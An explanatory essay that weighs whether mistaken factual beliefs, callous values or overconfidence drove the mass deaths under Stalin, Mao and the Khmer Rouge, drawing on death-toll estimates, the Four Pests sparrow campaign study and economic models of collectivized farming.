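# False Beliefs or Bad Values: What Caused Mass Death Under Utopian Regimes

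## The question, the cases and two tests

Between 1932 and 1979, tens of millions of people died of hunger, overwork and execution under the communist governments of Joseph Stalin in the Soviet Union, Mao Zedong in China and Pol Pot in Cambodia. All three leaders claimed to be building a better society, and historians still disagree about how that project killed so many of the people it was meant to help. Some of the policies rested on plain mistakes about farming and economics. Others seem to have come from leaders who cared little who died. The difference matters to anyone who hopes more intelligent rulers would do less harm, because good reasoning can correct a mistake but has no obvious power to change what a person wants. It would matter a great deal if biology or technology made idealists more intelligent and they then came to power.

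A decision Mao made in March 1959 shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from indifference. China was in the second year of the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialize quickly and reach full communism within a few years. At a closed meeting in Shanghai, he told the Communist Party to raise procurement, the grain farmers were forced to sell to the state at quotas and prices it set, to as much as a third of the harvest. This was far more than the state had ever taken, according to *Key Arguments*, historian Frank Dikötter's summary of his book on the famine that followed.

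The order may have been a mistake. Officials had been reporting enormous harvests, and taking a third of harvests that large would have left plenty to eat. Dikötter thinks this explanation is largely a myth that holds at most for the autumn of 1958, and that in most cases the Party knew it was starving people. He cites a remark from the same meeting that people starve when food is short, and that it is "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest have enough food. In *A calamity made by man*, a newspaper review of two books on the famine, O'Neill called the remark "proof irrefutable" that Mao condoned mass starvation.

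Mao's remarks are weaker proof than that. Schmalzer (2019) points out in *China's Great Leap Famine* that he was talking about industrial planning, and had just said that sharing resources evenly would ruin the Leap. She cites the historian Anthony Garnaut, who concluded that the people Mao would let starve were "not people at all, but large-scale industrial projects". Another version of the remarks, in notes dated the following day, supports Garnaut. In *The Chairman's Interjections during Comrade Bo Yibo's Report on Industrial Production* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1959), Mao asks whether everyone should die or only half if nobody gets enough to eat. He then turns directly to a list of 1,078 construction projects and asks why the planners should start so many if they cannot finish them. Yang Jisheng, who wrote a major Chinese history of the famine, has disputed that Mao ever spoke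 the words in the better-known version.

Garnaut's reading is probably right, and if so, the remark tells us little about whether Mao would let villagers die. But Mao still gave the order to take a third of the grain, and what that order shows about him depends on what he believed about the harvest and what he would have done had he believed otherwise. The same uncertainty applies to much larger decisions in all three countries. How many of the deaths came from factual errors that better reasoning might have corrected, and how many from values and certainty that it would not have changed?

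### The four cases

Soviet collectivization, the merging of family farms into large farms under state direction, became compulsory in late 1929. Stalin's government meant to fund rapid industrialization from the countryside. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 per cent of rural households lived on collective farms, and the state was taking grain to feed the cities, to export and to store. Famine followed in 1932–33. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) estimates that about seven million people died, some 40 per cent of them in Ukraine and between 1 and 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. Naumenko's *Stalin's Famine* gives a range of 6 to 10 million for the whole country.

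In the Soviet terror of 1937–38, people died because officials condemned them, not because a harvest had failed. Stalin's political police, the NKVD, arrested roughly one and a half million people, many of them as spies, saboteurs or members of hostile classes. Police records list about 680,000 death sentences for the two years. Further deaths occurred in prisons and labour camps.

China's Great Leap Forward began in 1958. Mao expected to overtake Britain in steel and to reach communism before the Soviet Union did. The Party merged village cooperatives into communes of about 5,500 households, which ate in shared kitchens, while millions of farmers left the fields to smelt iron in backyard furnaces. Bramall's *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* reports that grain output fell from 198 million tonnes in 1958 to 137 million in 1961. By the longest dating, the famine lasted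 until 1962. An outline by the Association for Asian Studies gives estimates of 23 to 55 million dead, with 30 million cited most often. Some scholars estimate as few as 17 million, according to a newspaper report quoted in Facts and Details' *Great Famine of Maoist-Era China*.

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement under Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from 17 April 1975 to 7 January 1979. They drove the population of the towns into the countryside, put the country to forced agricultural labour, and dismantled its administration and most of its medical care. *The boundaries of genocide* (Heuveline, 2015) estimates that there were 1.9 million more deaths than normal, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.2 to 2.8 million. The middle figure is about a fifth of everyone who lived in the country at any time in those years. The death toll was far lower than China's, but several times larger as a share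 of the population.

### Starvation, execution and the width of the estimates

These totals combine deaths from starvation with killings, in proportions that differ from case to case. Most deaths in the Soviet famine came from hunger and the diseases that accompany it, while most deaths in the terror were executions. For China, Dikötter estimates that 2 to 3 million of at least 45 million dead were beaten or tortured to death or buried alive, which he calls a very rough approximation. In Cambodia, violence caused the larger part of the deaths. Heuveline's middle estimate is 1.09 million violent deaths, with an interval from about 730,000 to 1.46 million. *KRT releases demographic survey results* (O'Toole, 2010) reports that demographers working for the tribunal that tried the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders reached a similar split, with 800,000 to 1.3 million violent deaths out of a total of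 1.75 to 2.2 million.

Famine deaths and deliberate killings are harder to separate than they look in the statistics. Dikötter describes Chinese cadres, the local officials who carried out Party policy, withholding food from villagers who had spoken out, worked slowly or made themselves disliked. Those victims are counted as famine deaths, although the cadres had chosen them.

Estimates vary widely because nobody counted most of the bodies. Demographers calculate excess deaths by subtracting the deaths expected under normal mortality from total deaths, and both numbers are uncertain. For the Soviet famine, Levchuk, Wolowyna and colleagues (2020), in *Regional 1932–1933 Famine Losses*, reconstructed the population year by year between the 1926 and 1939 censuses and corrected the registers for unrecorded deaths. They estimated normal mortality by drawing a line between the death rates of 1931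 and 1935, then subtracted the expected deaths from the corrected total. This gave 3.94 million excess deaths in Ukraine and 3.32 million in Russia, excluding Kazakhstan, for 1932 to 1934. If hunger had already raised the death rate in 1931, the line starts too high and the toll is too low. Other estimates for Ukraine range from 2.6 million, the upper figure in Naumenko (2021), *The Political Economy of Famine*, to 5 million.

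Estimates also depend on the period counted. Levchuk told a news conference that losses across the Soviet Union were 8.7 million over the three years, according to Kyiv Post's *Demographers say almost 4 million Ukrainians killed*. Some of the difference between that figure and the usual seven million may come from the extra year.

Bramall doubts that scholars will ever agree on a death toll for China's famine. Families and officials under-reported infant deaths, and there is no single correct way to estimate how many people would have died without the famine, since more children would have been born and some of them would have died in infancy. He is also sceptical of Dikötter's figure of 45 million, which restates an older claim by a member of an official team whose task, Bramall says, was to discredit Mao's rule. He does not accept that local officials must have recorded deaths honestly,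 since an official who exaggerated them might get his grain quota reduced.

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998. Heuveline therefore projected the population forward from the 1962 census to the day the Khmer Rouge took power, and backward from the 1998 census to the day they fell. The gap between the two, after allowing for births, migration and ordinary deaths, was his estimate of excess deaths. He treated 47 of the quantities as uncertain, drew values for them at random within plausible limits, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. To estimate the violent deaths, he compared the ages and sexes of the missing with the pattern that hunger and disease normally leave. Men account for over 80 per cent of the violent deaths. The estimate of the total toll is imprecise, but it makes some political claims very unlikely. Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror* records that Pol Pot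 admitted to 800,000 deaths and that the Vietnamese-backed government that replaced him claimed three million. Heuveline puts the chance that the true toll is below one million at about one in 200, and the chance that it is above three million at about the same.

Even the lowest credible death tolls are catastrophic, and the argument over causes does not depend on which estimate is right. The split between deaths from starvation and deaths from killing matters more, because miscalculation can cause a famine but can hardly explain mass shootings.

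### Beliefs, values and certainty

A factual belief is a belief about how the world is or what an action will cause, and evidence can show it to be true or false. For example, Chinese officials believed that killing the country's sparrows would save grain. A ruler with any moral outlook could have found out whether this was true by studying birds, insects and crops.

A value is what a person wants for its own sake, and how much he wants it compared with other things, such as the lives of strangers. Dikötter counts some ten million dead in Sichuan by 1962. That year the province's Party leader, Li Jingquan, compared the Great Leap to the Long March, the Communists' retreat of the 1930s, which only one in ten had survived. "We are not weak, we are stronger," he said, "we have kept the backbone." If Li meant it, he valued the Party's strength above the lives of those who had died, and correcting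 his beliefs about farming would not have changed that.

Certainty is holding a belief or a value so firmly that one dismisses or punishes evidence against it. Schmalzer describes an August 1957 article in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, about a county in Shanxi province where 90 per cent of collective farm members complained that they were short of grain. The Party responded with a course of political education, after which only 10 per cent still thought so. The article presented this as a success.

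These definitions are hard to apply because leaders with different beliefs and values can give the same order. In an invented example, officials report a harvest of 450 kilograms of grain per person, and a leader who wants everybody fed orders 150 kilograms of it for the cities. He expects to leave each villager 300 kilograms, well above the 200 or so that Bramall gives as subsistence. The real harvest is 250 kilograms, so the villagers keep 100 and starve. A second leader knows that the harvest is 250 kilograms, wants 150 of them for the cities and for export, and accepts that people will die. He signs the same order, so a historian who has only the order cannot tell which leader signed it.

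Real decisions usually mixed factual beliefs with values. In November 1958 *People's Daily* defended the concentration of steel in a few big projects by comparing it to saving eggs. People who eat their eggs now get one meal, it argued, while people who wait for them to hatch will have eggs for good. This argument combines a factual claim that the eggs will hatch with a value judgment about how hungry it is acceptable for other people to be in the meantime, and a reader could accept it without noticing that it contained both.

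Leaders' own words are poor evidence of what they thought. As the Shanghai remark showed, a figure of speech can be mistaken for a policy. Mao could also sound humane. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung* he complains that cadres exaggerate output, and that the main trouble is their "lack of concern over the people's livelihood". A leader might say this because he cared, or because he wanted subordinates to take the blame. In its official verdict on the period, from 1981, the Party wrote of "errors" and of leaders "impatient for quick results", and did not mention the famine as such. The Party intended to go on ruling, so it had good reason to prefer error to other explanations.

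The absence of a written order is no easier to interpret. Researchers have found no document in which Stalin orders a famine in Ukraine, and some historians conclude that he did not intend one. Markevich and colleagues found that the state took more grain from provinces with more ethnic Ukrainians than from others with similar harvests in 1932, even though communist doctrine held all nationalities to be equal. How a government handled grain is better evidence of its priorities than its doctrine, though conduct also needs interpreting.

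### Two tests

The correction test is one way to interpret the question. We keep a leader's values as they were, replace his false belief with a true one, and consider whether the deaths would still have happened. In the grain example, the first leader would cut his quota as soon as he learned the real size of the harvest, so his false belief caused the deaths. The second leader has no false belief to replace, so the deaths would still have happened. The answer can also be partial, since a true belief might have saved some villages while others still starved.

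Nobody can run this test, because it concerns a history that did not happen. To judge what a leader would have done, one must already have some idea of his values, which are half of what is in dispute. False beliefs also come in clusters. A ruler who learned that the grain was not in the barns might conclude that the peasants had buried it, and one would then have to correct that belief too. The test also assumes that the leader accepts the true belief, so it is of limited use if no one could have persuaded him.

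The disclosure test relies more on the historical record. It depends on when a leader learned that people were dying and what he did next. If he stopped the policy and sent food, that is evidence of error. If he carried on, simple ignorance cannot explain the deaths after that date, although it may still explain the earlier ones. Much of the dispute over Mao is about what he knew and when, and how he responded. According to Frank Dikötter's *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, Mao received many reports of the horror in the countryside and pushed for still more grain. Defenders of a more forgiving view have to show that the reports came later or contained less, or that he did not believe them. Arguments about the 1959 Lushan meeting, where his defence minister criticized the Leap, depend on these points.

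Continuing a policy after learning of deaths does not prove callousness, however. A leader may know of hunger in one province but not its scale. He may dismiss the reports as enemy propaganda, in which case his fault is excessive certainty. He may also believe the reports but wrongly think that stopping would kill more people. Changing course does not prove kindness either, since starving peasants grow less grain and he may only want a larger harvest. For the terror and the Cambodian executions, the test should use the date, if any, when the leader learned that the victims were innocent, because whoever orders a killing knows about the death in advance.

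Both tests are also limited because they examine only one man at the top. Bramall found that the variation in death rates among Sichuan's counties looked essentially random, and he infers that local cadres' choices decided how bad the famine became. If he is right, even a complete account of Mao's beliefs and values would leave much of the variation unexplained, and we would have to ask the same questions about thousands of lesser officials.

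Historians and economists have given three main answers. Some blame error and argue that the leaders wanted their people fed and prosperous, but killed them through false beliefs about how farms and economies work. Others blame values and argue that the leaders understood well enough what they were doing, but gave very little weight to the lives of peasants and supposed enemies. A third group blames certainty, in the rulers and in the institutions they built, which protected errors that others could see and had tried to report. Schmalzer quotes Yang Jisheng's view that "a system without a corrective mechanism is the most dangerous of all systems".

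## Mistaken farming methods and the deaths they caused

The case that false beliefs caused mass death is easiest to make about farming methods. A few test strips can show whether sowing more thickly raises a field's yield, and the answer doesn't depend on politics. During the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese government pressed farmers to sow too thickly, dig too deep and kill the birds that ate insects in their fields. Economists have estimated how much killing the birds reduced the grain harvest and how many people died as a result.

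### Close planting and deep ploughing

Close planting meant sowing seed far more densely than farmers normally did. Genetic Literacy Project's *How China engineered its agricultural revolution* (2026) traces it to a theory held by Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who came to dominate Soviet biology under Stalin. Lysenko believed that plants of the same species do not compete with each other. If he had been right, crowded plants would have yielded as much as well-spaced ones, and a farmer who sowed three times the seed would have harvested three times the grain.

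Plants of one species compete closely because they need the same things from the same layer of soil at the same time. Crowded seedlings shade each other and share the same water and nutrients, so each one grows thin and sets less grain. Beyond a certain density, extra plants add nothing to the harvest, and at still higher densities they reduce it. Sowing the extra seed also wastes grain that people could have eaten.

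A decade before the Great Leap, other biologists had told Lysenko that members of the same species compete. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, a history of his campaign, he professed to follow Darwin but rejected such competition, and held that organisms adapt directly to their surroundings rather than through selection. He denied competition within a species in a popular Moscow periodical on 4 November 1947, and by the end of the month four scientists had answered him, including the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen and the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin. Lysenko had already written to Stalin for support, arguing that genetics served eugenics and racism and was irrelevant to farming. Even if he had been right about genetics, that would not have shown how densely wheat should be sown.

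Lysenko had made his name with vernalization, a better idea than his later denial of competition. Winter wheat needs a cold spell before it will flower, so farmers sow it in autumn and risk losing it to frost. *Anti-science kills* describes how Lysenko's group moistened and chilled the seed so that it would be ready to grow in spring. Chilling does have this effect, but Lysenko went on to claim that plants pass such acquired traits to their offspring. He published his denial of competition fourteen years after the Soviet famine of 1932–33 ended, so that error cannot explain any of the famine's deaths.

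Deep ploughing was meant to loosen the soil so that plants would grow stronger roots. Ordinary ploughing rarely goes below 20 centimetres. The Genetic Literacy Project says that farmers planted seeds a metre down, and an economic history, *25. What was the Great Leap Forward?*, says up to two metres. Both figures are probably the depth of digging, not sowing. A wheat seed buried that deep would use up its stored food long before it reached the light, and local accounts describe people turning the earth with shovels and hoes as well as ploughs.

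Deep ploughing can help where a hard layer blocks roots and water. Where the fertile topsoil is thin, it buries the good soil and brings up poor soil. It also takes a great deal of labour. The campaign prescribed it for all soils. Stevan Harrell, who has written about the ecology of the Leap, told the Sinica Podcast that his account was above all a critique of "linear thinking". The phrase fits both deep ploughing and heavy sowing, because officials assumed that if some ploughing and some seed are good for a crop, more must be better.

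Nobody seems to have estimated how much either method reduced the grain harvest. An estimate would require comparing places that adopted the method with similar places that did not, but the government promoted both methods across the country while it was also setting up communes and sending farmers to make steel. A poor harvest in a closely planted county could have had any of these causes. The effect of killing sparrows is easier to study because some counties had few sparrows to begin with.

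### The campaign against sparrows

The plan to kill sparrows dates from 1955, when the Chinese government was drafting a long-term programme for agriculture. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that farmers complained to Mao that sparrows ate their grain. He added the birds to a list of pests to be eliminated within seven years, alongside rats, flies and mosquitoes. The other three spread disease, but sparrows were listed only because they ate grain.

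The farmers were right that sparrows eat grain, especially in winter. In spring and summer, sparrows also eat many insects, which can make up 70 to 80 per cent of a fledgling's diet. These include locusts, rice borers and planthoppers, all of which destroy crops. Whether sparrows reduce a harvest therefore depends on whether they eat more grain than those insects would have eaten, but Mao had counted only the grain the sparrows ate.

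Many Chinese scientists objected to killing sparrows. The best known was Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He pointed out that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects, and had to bring in sparrows from abroad. Zhu also cited cities in the United States and Australia that had imported sparrows to control pests. He did not claim to know whether killing sparrows would do more good than harm in China, and asked for more research before anyone decided. Mao could have listened to such advice, since by the mid-1950s he had enlisted natural scientists to help draft a twelve-year plan for the country's development, according to *Killing Sparrows to Grow*.

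He went ahead anyway, pressing for the eradication of sparrows at meeting after meeting between March and May 1958. Millions of people tore down nests, smashed eggs and shot at birds with slingshots. They also banged pots and pans to keep the sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Some sparrows took refuge in the grounds of the Polish embassy in Beijing, which refused to let the hunters in. A crowd surrounded the embassy and drummed for two days, and the Poles then shovelled away the dead birds.

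Official records put the number of sparrows killed at about two billion. Researchers distrust this figure because local officials had political reasons to inflate it, according to *The Four Pests campaign and China's Great Famine* (2026), VoxDev's interview with Shaoda Wang, an economist who studied the campaign. But the birds had nearly vanished from China within two years, and in 1959 insects spread through the countryside and stripped the trees in several large cities.

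### Measuring the lost harvests

Nobody had counted the sparrows beforehand, so Frank and colleagues estimated how well each county suited them. They used recent sightings by birdwatchers and an ecological model to find the range of temperature, rainfall, altitude and soil in which sparrows live, then used the model to score each county on how closely its conditions matched. A county with a high score probably had more sparrows to lose in 1957.

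Harvest figures posed a similar problem because officials had exaggerated them. The economists instead used county gazetteers, which are local histories compiled from archives. Most were compiled in the 1990s, when nobody had a harvest target to meet. They gave usable figures for 610 rural counties, of which 421 grew rice and 495 grew wheat.

They then compared how harvests changed after 1957 in counties with high and low scores. In an invented example, output falls from 100 to 70 in a county full of sparrows and from 100 to 80 in a county with hardly any. Both suffered from the general disorder of the Leap, which might account for a fall of 20 in each. The extra 10 in the first county is the estimated effect of losing the sparrows. The economists' equation extends this comparison to every county and year:

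*output = (effect of suitability in that year × the county's score) + county constant + year constant + error*

The county constant accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as better soil, and the year constant accounts for anything that affected the whole country at once. With both included, the economists estimated the effect of suitability in each year relative to 1957.

Between 1958 and 1961, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows than another lost an extra 5.3 per cent of its rice and 8.7 per cent of its wheat. Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less damage, and their production rose in the counties that had suited sparrows, especially after the government let farmers grow them on private plots in 1960. Only 206 counties reported sweet potatoes, but the contrast supports the view that insects caused the grain losses, since exhausted workers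 or a drought would probably have harmed all three crops.

To get a national figure, the economists multiplied each county's score by the estimated effects for 1959 to 1961 and added up the results. The losses came to 23.2 million tonnes of rice and 3.8 million tonnes of wheat. This was 8.7 per cent of normal national output, and 19.6 per cent of the gap between the actual harvests and those expected from earlier growth. Under other reasonable assumptions, that second share ranges from about 13 to 26 per cent. Most of the collapse therefore had other causes. Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute the collapse to a failure of central planning.

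### How far to trust the estimate

Frank and colleagues tested whether the suitability score was a good guide to where sparrows lived in 1957. They applied the method in the United States, where trained observers have counted birds along fixed routes for decades. Scores for 518 species predicted where the observers found more birds. The economists also found that counties with high scores had not warmed more than others since the 1950s. If they had, modern sightings could have been misleading.

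The scores may also describe the wrong species. The economists describe the house sparrow as the dominant sparrow, but the encyclopedia entry *Four Pests campaign* names the Eurasian tree sparrow as the one that nearly died out in China. The two are related and both live around farms, but their ranges are not identical. If the scores are for the wrong bird, they measure each county's loss less accurately. Random errors of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it was, but errors correlated with climate could distort it in either direction.

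Counties that suited sparrows might also have differed in other ways that mattered after 1957, such as having land better suited to rice or wheat. But the economists found only weak correlations between the scores for sparrows and for crops, and allowing for crop suitability changed the results little. A more serious possibility is that officials who killed sparrows eagerly also carried out the rest of the Leap eagerly. Provinces that reported more dead sparrows did have more people eating in communal kitchens, although the economists attribute most of this link to three unusual provinces. They found no clear link between sparrow killing and either steel production or the earlier campaign against supposed rightists.

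The detailed results for rice are less consistent than this summary suggests. Controlling for the measures of political zeal alone cuts the estimated loss for 1960 by more than half, and the remainder could be due to chance. Also controlling for weather, steel, population and provincial trends makes the loss larger than the original estimate. Even in 1956, before the mass killing of sparrows began, rice output in the counties that suited them was about as far below its 1957 level, relative to other counties, as it would be in 1959. A few extreme values seem to explain the 1956 gap, because removing the top and bottom 5 per cent almost eliminates it but leaves a large gap in 1960 and 1961.

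As a check on plausibility, the economists simulated what happens to insects when their predators decline. They used a standard pair of equations from ecology, in which *x* is the number of pests and *y* the number of predators:

*change in pests = rx − αxy*

*change in predators = βxy − Dy*

Pests multiply at the rate *r*, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on the sizes of both populations and a constant, *α*. Predators breed by eating pests and die at the rate *D*. The two populations hold steady when the number of predators equals *r/α*, because predators then eat pests as fast as new ones appear. If predators fall below that number, the pest population grows, and the increase compounds. In 2,000 runs, the economists removed between 1 and 20 per cent of the predators, and crop damage rose by as much as 40 per cent. Their estimates from the real harvests were close to the average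 of the runs. They had to borrow the rates from other settings, so the simulation shows only that losses of this size are possible without a complete collapse of natural pest control.

Killing the sparrows very likely reduced the harvest, given the biology, the timing and the pattern across crops. The figure of one-fifth is a rough estimate and much less certain.

### Higher quotas and two million deaths

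Frank and colleagues found that grain procurement rose in the counties that had suited sparrows, where insects did the most damage, even as harvests there fell. By 1959, the share of the crop that the state took had risen by about three percentage points more in the half of counties with higher scores for sparrow suitability than in the other half.

The economists infer that the government really expected larger harvests where the most sparrows had died. A 1960 speech by Tan Zhenlin, a vice premier, supports this inference. He declared the campaign a success and said that "crop yield has been growing steadily". Another explanation is that local officials who had boasted of killing many sparrows felt obliged to report large harvests too, and the state based its quotas on those reports. Either way, the false belief reduced the harvest and increased the amount the state took from it.

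Deaths rose most in these counties in 1960, the worst year of the famine. A county one standard deviation higher in suitability had 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people that year, when the average was 33.9. Across the country, the effects add up to 1,954,169 deaths between 1959 and 1961, or 6.5 per cent of the economists' estimate of the famine's toll. Wang told VoxDev that the number was more than two million.

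These figures are less certain than those for crops. When the economists pool 1958 to 1961 and use the full range of scores, they cannot distinguish the effect on deaths from zero. When they divide the counties into a higher and a lower half, they find about five extra deaths per 1,000 people a year. In alternative calculations, they attribute between 1.8 and 6.7 per cent of the death toll to the killing of sparrows, or roughly 550,000 to two million deaths, so the published figure is close to the top of their own range. The percentage also depends on which estimate of the total toll is used. Two million deaths would be about 4 per cent of Dikötter's 45 million, but over 11 per cent of the lowest estimates, around 17 million.

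On any of these figures, the great majority of the famine's victims would have died even without the campaign against sparrows. The campaign accounts for a much smaller share of the deaths than of the lost grain. A lost harvest kills people only if nobody makes up the shortage, and the economists think the campaign would probably not have killed so many if the state had not kept taking grain under rigid procurement rules. Lower quotas could have saved many of the same people that sparing the sparrows would have saved. The deaths attributed to each cause, such as the two million attributed to killing sparrows, should therefore not be expected to add up to the total.

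### What a true belief would have changed

Mao's belief about sparrows passes the correction test very clearly. He wanted more grain, but killing sparrows left him with less. Communist doctrine didn't require killing them, so if he had understood the effect on grain in 1958, he would have had no reason to order the campaign, whatever he felt about peasants.

At the end of 1959, with insects spreading, prominent scientists objected again to the killing of sparrows. In November Zhang Jinfu, the Party secretary of the Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on the harm and good that sparrows do, with figures on their diet and findings from abroad. Mao read it and had it passed to the Academy's scientists, who held two conferences on the subject. In March 1960 he decided to stop the killing and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. As far as anyone can tell, his wider aims had not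 changed, so his new belief about sparrows was enough to end the policy.

The warnings Mao had ignored were much like the report he accepted. The difference was that by the end of 1959 the insects had arrived. An error can therefore last for years even when the person who holds it gains nothing from it and has experts who could correct it. Mao did have some prestige at stake by then, because he had personally promoted the campaign, but this cannot explain why he dismissed the objections at the outset.

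Mao's haste also makes it harder to conclude that he was simply mistaken. Zhu had asked for research, and the government could have killed the sparrows in a few counties and watched the harvest for a season or two. Instead, Mao tried the idea on the whole country at once. A leader who is very afraid of causing hunger will run a trial before risking everyone's food, so Mao may have skipped one because he cared too little about the people who would go hungry if he was wrong. It is equally possible that he skipped it because he was certain he was right.

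The warnings came before the mass killing of sparrows, so heeding them would have prevented the whole loss, as many as two million lives by the economists' main estimate. Ending the killing in March 1960 helped little at first. The sparrows were nearly gone, and the government reportedly had to import 250,000 from the Soviet Union, although Frank and colleagues could not find a formal record of the purchase. Rice and wheat yields took until 1965 to return to their earlier levels, according to a Cato Institute brief on the study. The state did not adjust procurement in the affected counties to match their smaller harvests until 1961, so during the deadliest year of the famine it was still collecting grain as though insects had not eaten part of the crop.

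## Mistaken expectations of collective farms and rapid industrialization

The campaign against sparrows accounts for about a fifth of China's missing grain. A larger part of the loss followed from an economic mistake that Soviet and Cambodian planners also made in their own ways. Planners in all three countries expected large, state-directed farms to grow far more food than family farms. The government could then use the extra grain to build industry, and the Soviet and Chinese plans also counted on spare farm workers. Much larger harvests would have let a poor country industrialize within a few years and still eat well, but without them, whatever went to industry came out of what the villages needed.

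### From Soviet planning to the Great Leap and Cambodia

Soviet economists expected collectivization to turn small household farming into large-scale mechanized production. This expectation had a reasonable starting point, since a tractor is little use on a family plot cut into strips but can pay for itself on a farm of a thousand hectares.

Stalin badly needed collective farms to produce more grain with fewer farmers, as the theory promised. In 1928 he had to feed 41 million more people than the tsar had ruled at the census of 1897, from farm output that had barely risen, according to *Comparing the Soviet and Chinese Famines* (2016). Over the next five years the Soviet urban population grew from 26 to 38 million. This need for grain is one reason to suspect that Soviet planners believed the theory too easily.

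China's leaders adopted the theory. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001), an economics study of why the harvest collapsed, quotes a speech Mao gave in July 1955. He warned that industrialization would run into "formidable difficulties" unless farming made a leap from small plots and animal-drawn tools to large mechanized farms. But merging farms did not supply them with machines, and the new collectives went on farming with hand tools and oxen. In 1957 all the farm machinery in China had a combined 1.7 million horsepower, less than one horsepower for every hundred rural workers.

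For a few years the theory seemed to work. Grain output rose from 170 million tonnes in 1954 to 195 million in 1957, while collectives spread across the country. But farmers also more than doubled their use of chemical fertilizer in those years, and the countryside was still recovering from decades of war. Anyone who simply compared harvests before and after collectivization would have credited the collectives with the whole increase.

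In 1958 the Chinese government acted as though the expected leap in farm output had already happened. It recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities and put millions more to work on furnaces and construction in the countryside. The number of people working in agriculture fell by 38 million in one year, a fifth of the total. Investment rose from 24.9 per cent of national income in 1957 to 43.8 per cent in 1959, most of it in heavy industry. A former commune official in Henan province told an economist that 1958 was "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest", because too few people were left to harvest the crops.

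The government also cut the area sown with grain by 13 per cent between 1957 and 1959. Officials worried about where to store all the grain they expected, and encouraged communes to grow cotton and other industrial crops instead. They discussed growing grain on only a third of the arable land, planting another third with other crops and trees, and leaving the rest fallow. An and colleagues attribute this scheme to Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, while Lin and Yang, in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*, attribute it to Mao. The government never fully carried it out, but the proposal shows that whoever made it did not expect a shortage.

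The Khmer Rouge reversed the movement of workers. They emptied the towns, sent the people to work in the fields, and planned to industrialize later with the money from rice exports. Their four-year plan, drafted in 1976 for 1977 to 1980, set an average target of about three tonnes of unhusked rice per hectare. Before the war, Cambodian farmers had harvested little more than one. The leaders expected irrigation works, dug largely by hand, to make up the difference. If a district had promised the state a third of a three-tonne harvest and its fields then yielded one tonne, it would have owed the entire crop. Earlier yields were well known in a country of rice farmers, so the planners had the information they needed to doubt the target.

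### How the planner's choices reduce the next harvest

An, Li and Yang built a mathematical model of a planner who acts on the theory. In the model, people work either in farming or in industry, and the planner decides how many do each. He also decides how much grain to take from each farm worker. What the worker keeps is his food for the following year, and the food determines how hard he can work:

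*strength this year = δ × strength last year + food eaten this year*

The constant *δ* is the part of last year's strength that carries over. The economists set it at a quarter, so a worker who eats badly weakens quickly. His harvest depends on his strength and on *a*, the productivity of the farming system:

*harvest per farm worker = a × f(strength)*

The function *f* rises with strength, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Collectivization enters the model through *a*. The planner believes it will raise *a*, but it actually lowers *a*.

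Industry uses up grain, both as food for its workers and as raw material. The economists set the total at nine units per industrial worker. If *L* is the share of people who farm and *p* is the grain taken from each of them, the planner needs:

*p × L = 9 × (1 − L)*

In the economists' starting position, a farm worker grows 1.75 units of food, gives up 1 and eats 0.75, which is just enough to keep his strength constant. At that rate, 90 per cent of people must farm and 10 per cent can work in industry. Moving more people into industry requires taking more food from each remaining farmer.

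The planner wants as much industrial output as possible, but he would rather have it soon. He therefore tries to make this sum as large as he can:

*industry this year + β × industry next year + β² × industry the year after, and so on*

*β* measures his patience. If *β* is 0.9, output next year is worth nine-tenths as much to him as the same output now. The lower *β* is, the less he cares about later losses from his choices.

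In one simulation, the planner comes to believe in year five that collectivization has raised farm productivity by 40 per cent, when productivity has actually fallen by 5 per cent. He moves workers into industry and takes more grain from each remaining farmer, expecting plenty to be left. The harvest falls, but he still collects the higher amount, and the farmers have little to eat in year six. By then he has discovered the truth, so he sends workers back to the land and lowers procurement, but the farmers are too weak to work well and the harvest falls further. Recovery takes years. If he learned the truth a year later, the collapse would be deeper and longer.

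A similar sequence occurred in China. Grain output fell by 15 per cent in 1959 and another 16 per cent in 1960, and was still low in 1961 after the state had reduced procurement. Some survivors in villages near Beijing were too weak to plant or harvest. Because hungry people grow less food, overestimating the farms' output in a single year can reduce more than one harvest.

### What the harvest figures support

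To see how much each policy mattered, An and colleagues collected figures from 25 provinces for 1954 to 1977. In 1999 they also surveyed archives and local agricultural experts, since published statistics contained little about weather or the rules of collectives. They then estimated an equation relating each province's grain output to its land, labour, animals, machines, fertilizer and weather, and to how much grain farmers had kept from earlier harvests. They used 17 provinces for the complete equation because the others lacked some of the data.

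When farmers kept 10 per cent less grain than usual, output the following year was about 4 per cent lower. The economists used this and similar results to divide up the fall in output between 1957 and 1960:

| Cause | Share of the fall in grain output |
|---|---|
| Farmers weakened by lack of food, labelled excessive procurement | 51.7% |
| Labour, land and animals diverted from grain | 28.6% |
| Communal kitchens and related radical policies | 17.5% |
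| Weather | 16.2% |
| More fertilizer and irrigation, which offset part of the fall | −15.8% |

The earlier version of Li and Yang's study attributes 80 per cent of the fall to procurement and diversion together, and the version published in 2005 attributes 61 per cent. Both shares are more than half, but a difference of almost 20 points is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

The label "excessive procurement" also covers more than higher quotas, because how much grain farmers keep depends on the harvest as well as on what the state takes. By the economists' national figures, the countryside kept 273 kilograms per person in 1957 and 193 in 1959. If the state had collected the same tonnage in 1959 as in 1957, about 226 kilograms would have remained, so the smaller harvest alone accounts for more than half of the drop. Higher procurement made the drop larger, but to prevent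 it entirely the state would have had to take much less grain than it did in 1957.

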